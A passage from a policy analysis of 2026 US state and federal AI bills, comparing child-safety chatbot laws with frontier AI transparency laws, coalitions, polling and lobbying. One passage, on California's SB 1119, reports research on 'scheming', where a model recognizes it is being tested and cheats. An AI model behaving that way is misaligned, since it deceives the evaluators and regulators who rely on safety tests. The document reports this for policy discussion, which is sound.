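Senators Storer and Bosn introduced Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, on January 15. Like the other merged bills, it covered disclosure of both catastrophic risks and risks to minors. It would also have let the state keep some of the resulting records confidential.

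The legislature was considering a chatbot bill, LB 1185, at the same time as LB 1083. Governor Jim Pillen signed the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act on April 17, while LB 1083 did not become law. In March, the chatbot bill had looked less likely to pass than LB 1083 because it had not moved since a committee took it up in February. AI Law Wiki lists the act as LB 1185, but WashU Law lists it as LB 525, perhaps because Nebraska legislators often fold a stalled bill into another.

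In Nebraska, a narrow chatbot bill passed and a broader bill failed within the same few months. That matches what the critics predict, but it would also happen if the broader bill had fewer supporters.

### Illinois, where the frontier half passed alone

Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced several bills at once. The merged bill, SB 3261, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a single "public safety and child protection plan", and it included whistleblower protections and outside audits of large frontier developers (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Another bill, SB 3312, dealt only with frontier models, and a third would have restricted certain features for minors unless an adult gave permission.

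At an April hearing, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project argued for regulation, citing both families whose children had died by suicide and AI companies' own findings about biological weapons. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, warned of a patchwork of state laws. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) also describes SB 3444, a competing bill that OpenAI initiated. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published safety requirements and a transparency report.

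The merged bill still had no recorded vote in mid-May. Edly-Allen put the frontier rules into another bill, SB 315, under the title she had given SB 3312. Senator Laura Ellman sponsored SB 316, a bill on AI companions that, according to the Daily Herald, was meant to give struggling teenagers access to help. Legislators thus dropped the child protection plan from the frontier bill and addressed chatbots in a narrower one.

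SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. TechNet remained concerned about outside audits, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires, but legislators kept them. They did delay the law until 2028 and state that it gives private citizens no right to sue. (OpenAI's proposed immunity would have gone further, because it would also have blocked lawsuits under other laws.)

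Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6 and blamed Congress and the president for not passing something similar, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The strongest of the three state frontier laws, at least on audits, passed without child-protection provisions and with almost no votes against it. The bill did not need those provisions to win support in a Democratic state where the two best-known frontier developers favored it.

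### Chatbot bills with the same exemptions

If companies write the children's bills, passing them may not set the precedent safety advocates want. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely followed a law Oregon had just passed, but with similar changes that favored the companies.

Five of the six bills exempted chatbots built into another service. Transformer wrote that this could exempt Meta and Google, which both put chatbots into products people already use for other purposes. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive left all enforcement to the state attorney general. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, said an attorney general may not have the staff or money to enforce them.

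The last change concerned when companies had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill applied some rules only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was under 18, and Arizona's only if a minor held an account. A company could have strong reason to suspect that a user was 14 and still not have to apply those rules. But the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said Hawaii's wording could push companies to check everyone's age, which would invade privacy.

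Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. In a separate investigation, McQue reported that Google was helping to write chatbot laws. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see".

Similar wording alone is weak evidence of coordination, because state legislators often copy each other, as New York did with California's SB 53. The matching exemptions are better evidence, since Oregon's law did not contain them.

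At least three of the six bills became law, in Idaho, Nebraska and Colorado. Colorado's had passed the House by only 40–24 after parents campaigned against it. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance worried that such bills would let legislators "feel like they did their job". Hiner, whose main concern is children, shares this fear with Leicht and the Colorado campaigner.

The fact that only the attorney general can enforce a bill is weak evidence that a company wrote it, though. SB 315 and the RAISE Act also leave penalties to the attorney general, and safety advocates count both as victories. Attorneys general can also be formidable. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The product exemptions are a worse precedent for frontier oversight. They rest on the idea that a chatbot stops being risky when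 a company puts it inside a search engine, which makes no sense for frontier models because their dangers do not depend on where a user finds them.

### The OpenAI and Common Sense Media ballot measure

In January 2026, three months after the veto of California's AB 1064, OpenAI tried to bypass the state legislature with the help of Common Sense Media, a leading child-safety group. They announced the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which they wanted to put to voters in November. They needed 546,651 valid signatures to get it on the ballot.

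The announcement split child-safety advocates. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, presented the deal as strategy and said he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted. But the groups that had been lobbying alongside him were not part of the negotiations. John Bennett, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, called this the first alarm bell, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

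Bennett's group and Tech Oversight California wrote to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. The measure defined the harms to children as "severe harms", which the groups said left out emotional distress from companion chatbots. Bennett also objected that if voters approved the measure, any later change would need a two-thirds vote in the legislature.

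In March a broader coalition sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the initiative fully. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, said the initiative would limit families' ability to sue and set a precedent for letting companies write the rules that govern them. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

The two-thirds rule would also have mattered to safety advocates, because it would have made the measure's child-safety audits hard to extend to other risks.

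The law eventually came from the legislature. By April, lawmakers had introduced SB 1119 and a matching Assembly bill, AB 2023, with annual risk assessments and some of the same disputed language. In a letter, *SB 1119 AND AB 2023* (2026), the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school opposed both bills unless lawmakers amended them. The institute asked whether toy manufacturers should be free to burn children as long as the burns were not severe.

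Although its letter was about children's chatbots, the institute said in its third objection that the required risk assessments should cover "scheming", meaning that a model recognizes that someone is testing it and cheats. It cited research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that found such behavior in models from all the major developers. The institute argued that assessments that left out scheming would not be even minimally competent.

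Scheming is a central worry of people concerned with loss of control, and a child-safety group reached the same worry by asking whether a safety test for children could be trusted. A regulator who solved that problem for chatbots would have solved part of it for frontier models. News reports of the signed law do not mention a scheming requirement, so there is no evidence yet that this shared concern has led to a shared rule.

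OpenAI supported SB 1119 and said it paired "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". But legislators can amend the law by an ordinary majority, and it exposes chatbot makers to liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm. Critics of the ballot measure can reasonably claim some credit for both features. The episode also gives safety advocates reason to be wary of relying on one ally, since Common Sense Media was willing to negotiate with a frontier developer without its usual partners.

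### Order, sponsors and clauses

California and New York passed both kinds of law, but that does not show that one helped the other. Both are large Democratic states that were regulating technology companies long before chatbots. A legislature willing to regulate AI may pass a children's bill and a frontier bill for the same reason.

Willingness to regulate does not fully explain which states passed frontier laws either. Washington, Oregon and Colorado also have Democratic legislatures and passed chatbot laws in 2026, but none of them has a frontier law. This counts against the claim that a children's law quickly leads to a frontier law, though a few months is too short to rule out a slower effect.

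The order in which the laws passed does little to support the precedent argument. None of the three states with frontier laws first passed a strict law on children's chatbots and then built on it. California signed its first two laws two weeks apart. New York's strict children's law came after its frontier law, and Illinois considered both kinds of bill in the same spring. The influence of earlier frontier laws is much clearer, since New York and Illinois both modeled their own on them.

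Shared sponsors are more encouraging. Bores, Edly-Allen and Fiefia all worked on both subjects, so the same legislators can evidently handle both without neglecting either. Sue Rezin, an Illinois Republican, is the best candidate for a legislator who moved from child protection to frontier risk. In April she presented a bill that would make companies liable for harm from chatbots and require parental consent for minors, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists her as a sponsor of the frontier law. Her reasons are not on record, and a few weeks is little time for a change of focus, but a Republican sponsor is valuable for a frontier bill.

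The strongest evidence of crowding out would be a legislator giving up a frontier provision in return for a children's one. Tennessee comes closest, but nobody has shown that such a trade happened there. The states also offer little evidence that legislatures run out of time. While HB 286 sat on Utah's House floor, the House passed two of Fiefia's other technology bills. The Illinois Senate passed a package that its Democratic members said covered child safety, privacy and transparency in schools. Opposition to the frontier half of Utah's bill stopped it, and attaching child protection did not overcome that opposition.

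## Whether the alliance and its public support extend beyond children

Supporters of child-protection bills hope that the groups campaigning for these bills will later campaign for oversight of frontier AI. Several child-safety groups already have, mainly in California and New York. Most of the national coalition behind the children's bills has not visibly done so, including the best-known conservative groups, whose support helps win Republican votes.

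### Child-safety groups that backed frontier laws

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) officially lists 48 supporters of the state's frontier AI law as of September 9, 2025. Many were AI safety groups, and others were labor unions or small technology companies. Only about five worked mainly on children or young people, including Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute.

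Two weeks later, 23 groups, most of which worked on children's issues or online safety, wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to sign the bill. The signers included Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council, which is better known for objecting to sex and violence on TV. In a press release from Senator Wiener's office, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media called the bill's passage "a triumph for transparency and trust".

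The 23 groups argued mostly from their experience with social media. Whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who worked at Facebook, had to speak out without legal protection, and the groups thought SB 53's protections would let future whistleblowers come forward sooner. They also noted that companies were putting their most advanced models into services that millions of young people already use. The letter mentions catastrophic risk only in passing and never mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The groups had their own reasons to want a transparency law, so their support will probably last longer than if they had given it as a favor to an ally. But those reasons might not lead them to support a bill on, say, licensing models.

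Some of the groups had already worked together against the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* lists ten other groups that supported its petition. By late September, seven of the ten had publicly backed SB 53, though one of them, Encode, had sponsored the bill.

In December 2025, more than 100 parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, urged New York Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill. Their letter discussed bioweapons and large-scale automated crime, so the parents were lobbying for the bill because of the frontier risks it addresses.

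But they also wrote that the act would stop a company from releasing a model that encourages minors to harm themselves. The act concerns mass casualties and would not have covered that, so some of the parents may have thought they were supporting a broader bill. The parents asked Hochul to sign the version the legislature had passed, but she insisted on a weaker one. Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against the big technology companies, also supported the act and said youth activists from across the country did too.

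### The national coalition

The coalitions for federal children's bills are much larger. In October 2025, more than 400 organizations, from Heritage Action to the NAACP, asked Congress to pass KOSA, according to Fairplay's *Over 400 Groups Urge Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) counted more than 60 organizations supporting the GUARD Act when it endorsed the bill.

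*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) lists the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the National Parents Union and the Family Research Council among the GUARD Act's supporters. None of these four groups appears among SB 53's supporters or signed the letter to Newsom. The Young People's Alliance, however, supported both the GUARD Act and SB 53. Its director praised the House version of the GUARD Act in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, 2026).

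| Group | Child-safety and liability bills | Frontier bills |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | AB 1064, AI LEAD Act, CHATBOT Act | Sponsored SB 53 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | CHATBOT Act | Wants federal audits and safety standards |
| Future of Life Institute | Wrote its own model bill | SB 53 |
| Common Sense Media | Sponsored AB 1064 | SB 53 |
| Young People's Alliance | GUARD Act | SB 53 |
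| Transparency Coalition | AI LEAD Act | SB 53 |
| Fairplay | KOSA, AI LEAD Act; welcomed the GUARD Act | Not among SB 53's listed supporters |
| National Center on Sexual Exploitation | KOSA, GUARD Act, AI LEAD Act, CHATBOT Act | Not among SB 53's listed supporters |

This comparison is a bit unfair to the national groups, which have little reason to comment on a California bill. A federal frontier bill is a better test. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one in September 2025, Hawley's press release named no supporting groups. A month later, parents and advocacy groups joined him to launch the GUARD Act.

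### Safety groups that backed children's bills

Support in the other direction is easier to find. Encode supported AB 1064, the California chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. It also endorsed the AI LEAD Act alongside Fairplay and several parents' groups. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Encode's Adam Billen argued that Congress was wrong to shield social media companies from liability and that the same companies were now building advanced AI.

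Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) both endorsed the CHATBOT Act, the parental-controls bill by Cruz and Schatz, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026). Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that parents who favored the GUARD Act had criticized other proposals for offering only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". They did not name the CHATBOT Act, but it seems to fit their description, since OpenAI had already approved of it. A group can support both bills, but by endorsing this one, two leading safety groups backed an approach those parents thought too weak.

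Safety groups and parents were on the same side in March 2026, when about 70 groups, including ARI and Encode, asked House leaders not to advance the House version of KOSA. They wanted the Senate's duty of care and objected that the House bill would override stronger state laws. They also pointed out that a lobbyist for NetChoice, a technology trade association, had acknowledged talk of using a children's package to get preemption of state AI laws through Congress.

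This is the closest child-safety groups have come to publicly refusing such a trade. But most of their argument concerned state laws that protect children, and only nine of the roughly 70 groups had publicly supported SB 53, so the letter can't easily be read as a defense of that bill.

### A safety group writes its own children's bill

Besides endorsing other people's bills, the Future of Life Institute published its own template for state legislators in July 2026, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026). The bill would require an independent evaluator to certify any chatbot that minors might use before it goes on the market.

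The evaluator would test for five kinds of harm to minors:

- harm to mental health, including emotional dependency
- physical harm to the child or others
- misuse of children's data
- design unsuited to a child's age
- financial exploitation

A state agency would write the standards within 180 days and review them every year. It would choose the evaluator from a list of at least five, and no evaluator could serve the same company for more than two cycles in a row. The company would pay into a public fund instead of paying the evaluator directly. The model would need a new evaluation after any substantive change or after 12 months.

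The evaluator would have to hold long conversations with the chatbot while posing as minors of different ages, and separately try to break its safeguards. Its reports would be public. A company would be liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if the company had taken all reasonable care, and it could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

The bill has no section on catastrophic risk, but a state that enacted it would have independent evaluators, the power to keep a model off the market and a legal rule for models that do things their developers did not intend. These are much more useful for frontier oversight than the GUARD Act's age checks. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media wanted child-safety audits that could lead to wider ones, and this bill, drafted by a safety group, includes them. A legislator still has to introduce the bill and keep these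 provisions in it. The sponsors of AB 1064 could not keep such provisions in theirs.

### Which bill the sponsors wrote first

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their frontier AI bill before the GUARD Act. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), introduced on September 29, 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department information about a system before deploying it. Hawley was circulating a draft of the GUARD Act by October 14, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025), and he introduced it on October 28.

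So the GUARD Act did not lead these two senators to frontier oversight. The parents' hearing on September 16 came before both bills and could have influenced both. But the senators justified the testing bill on grounds of national security, civil liberties and jobs, and did not mention children (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). They already had a joint framework from 2023, so they had probably planned to act on advanced AI anyway.

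Three other sponsors fit the spillover theory better, because each backed a children's bill before a frontier AI proposal. Mark Warner and Chris Murphy were original sponsors of the GUARD Act, along with Hawley, Blumenthal and Katie Britt. Warner proposed a framework for testing frontier models nine months later, and Murphy joined Hawley's proposal on hacking by AI agents two or three months after that. Adam Schiff backed the CHATBOT Act in the spring of 2026 and wrote the MONITOR Act, one of the strictest frontier bills, by early December.

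The order alone does not show that one led to the other. The hacks of summer 2026 gave every senator a reason to propose frontier rules, and Warner, a longtime member of the Intelligence Committee, had reason to be interested in AI and security without a chatbot bill. Still, nobody in this group acted as though the GUARD Act was enough. In September 2026 Hawley was still promoting the testing bill. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and said, "I'd like to put a little more process around it".

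The same week, Lori Trahan, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who rarely appear at the same event, all spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. The event was not about children, so left and right can evidently ally over other worries about AI too.

### What the polls asked

Transformer reported 90% support for putting children ahead of growth in the technology sector, but the figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't quote the question or describe the sample. The choice is also easy, since few people will tell a pollster that they put the technology sector's growth ahead of children, and saying that children come first doesn't require them to accept an ID check or give up a service they use.

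In an October 2025 Gallup poll that asked a broader question, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Comparing two polls with different wording is risky, but if the gap is only about ten points, most of the support does not depend on mentioning children. However, "AI safety" is vague, and people who think of scams or data leaks would also agree with Gallup's statement.

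Advocates' own polls are less informative. In 2025, Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters about the proposed ban on state AI laws. More than four in five, including over three-quarters of Republicans, agreed that AI brings risks as well as exciting advances and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but that wording is hard to disagree with. A more useful finding is that nearly three-quarters wanted both the states and the federal government to play a role.

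No respondent in these polls was asked to choose between a child-protection bill and a frontier bill. Legislators can learn from the polls that voters like both kinds of rule, but not which kind they would lose votes for dropping.

### Which messages move people to act

People may favor a rule without doing anything to get it. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, tested which harms from AI make people willing to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and combined their answers into an index, on which environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

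This supports the view that catastrophic risk is a poor recruiting message, at least in Britain. It is weaker evidence for leading with harm to children, which the trial did not test separately, but anger about child safety rose sharply in people's written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualized images made by the chatbot Grok peaked.

Behavior outside the laboratory points the same way. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around that time more than 1,800 people signed a petition in one small Pennsylvania town against a data center, and the developers dropped the project. (Signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest, so the gap in numbers exaggerates the difference.)

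Children's cases may bring new people into AI politics, but it is unclear whether those people then care more or less about frontier risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested only the reverse, whether headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, and found that they mostly did not. To find out, researchers would have to show some people stories about children and chatbots and then ask everyone about a frontier bill. No published experiment appears to have done this.

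One survey trend is consistent with the crowding-out argument but is weak evidence for it. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Stories about chatbots and children multiplied in that period, but so did stories about jobs and data centers, and many people got used to AI. Any of these could have contributed to the decline. The alarm about frontier models in September 2026 may also have reversed it.

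### Money in the midterms

Donors linked to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz assembled a $125 million super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. These figures are for money raised or donated, so they do not measure how much either side spent on messages about children or catastrophic risk.

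Safety groups have less money than the industry, which is one reason for them to want allies who can attract attention without paying for it. The New York parents who wrote to Hochul complained about an industry super PAC's campaign against the RAISE Act. Their letter cost very little, and voters are more likely to trust parents than a technology company.

### The charge that children are a pretext

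Some conservatives think safety groups use children to sell rules that have another purpose. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* makes this charge about Utah's HB 286, which combined a plan for catastrophic risk with a plan for protecting children. The article calls the child-safety framing "mere window dressing" for a bill aimed at frontier developers.

Most of its evidence is about money and staff. It says Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, on January 14, 2026, five days before he introduced the bill. It also says the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby for the bill and commissioned the poll that showed overwhelming support. It traces both groups' funding or staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and names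 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's largest donors.

Some of this is right. Nick Beckstead, who runs the Secure AI Project, worked for years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Moskovitz funds, now called Coefficient Giving. The half of HB 286 on frontier AI closely followed SB 53. If a campaign group commissioned the poll, readers should discount the result somewhat.

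Other parts of the Dossier's article are weaker. It links Encode to Moskovitz through the Future of Life Institute, which it says funds Encode, but the institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The timing of the donation to Fiefia suggests that Encode wanted to help a legislator who was already on its side, because a bill of that length is unlikely to have been written in the five days after the donation. The article also mentions that Moskovitz reportedly has no children, which has no bearing on what the bill would do.

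The text of HB 286 does not support the phrase "window dressing" either. Most of the bill treated the two risks alike, and its name, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments, did not mention children. The Secure AI Project has also been open about both concerns. Its witness at the Illinois hearing talked about suicides and biological weapons.

A better version of the objection is that HB 286 would probably not have applied to Character.AI, a gap that legislators who set out only to protect children from chatbots would not have left. According to The Dossier, Encode nevertheless campaigned against the bill's opponents by accusing them of attacking children. If so, the article's claim that the bill went well beyond protecting children has some merit.

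Judging by Billen's public argument, Encode believes child safety and catastrophic risk belong together because the same companies are avoiding accountability for both. Its record supports this, since it backed the final version of AB 1064 and the CHATBOT Act. Neither contains rules on catastrophic risk, so a group that cared about children only as a pretext would have had little reason to back them. Parents who had lost children also publicly supported HB 286.

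The accusation can do damage even if it is mostly wrong. It is aimed at Republican legislators, whose votes a frontier bill needs in the Senate and in states like Utah. Safety groups can make it less convincing by saying plainly which parts of a bill concern children and which do not.

### The cost among civil-liberties groups

Civil-liberties groups object to many child-protection bills because they fear censorship and ID collection. In *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026), the ACLU told House members in June to vote against the children's package and said it would count the vote in its ratings of them. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, says its campaigns have produced more than 400,000 calls and emails to Congress against KOSA and similar bills. It expects the Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission to use the duty of care to suppress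 material for LGBTQ+ teenagers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar case against the GUARD Act in *Tell Congress*, warning that the bill would make chatbots check every user's age and could cover customer service tools and search assistants. The committee partly answered this objection by limiting age checks to companion chatbots.

These groups have much less to object to in a frontier transparency law, which does not require anyone to show ID. All eight listed opponents of SB 53 were business groups. Oakland Privacy supported the bill, and the Public Interest Privacy Center signed the letter to Newsom. Public Knowledge opposes the AI LEAD Act in its current form but endorsed the federal FRONTIER Act.

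The ACLU and EFF appear on neither side of the SB 53 list, so safety groups that back the GUARD Act are not giving up an active partnership with them, but they may be making a future one harder. This could matter in the next Congress, because some Democrats share the civil-liberties groups' concerns. According to Fight for the Future (2026), Senator Ed Markey missed the committee vote on KOSA and issued a statement that echoed those concerns. Markey wrote the Youth AI Privacy Act and does not object to protecting children from chatbots.

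Bills can protect children without checking everyone's age. ITIF suggests an optional "child flag" that parents would set once on a device so that apps and websites would block restricted content. The Future of Life Institute's template treats a user as a minor if the company actually knows the user is one, for example because the user has mentioned a birthday or school grade.

That would please privacy groups more than child-safety groups. When ARI, Encode and the parents' organizations attacked the House version of KOSA in March, one of their main complaints was that it protected children only if a company knew they were children or willfully ignored their age. They wanted companies to be responsible when they should have known, too. But the more a law requires companies to find out who is a child, the more likely they are to ask everyone for ID, so AI safety groups cannot fully satisfy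 both sets of allies.
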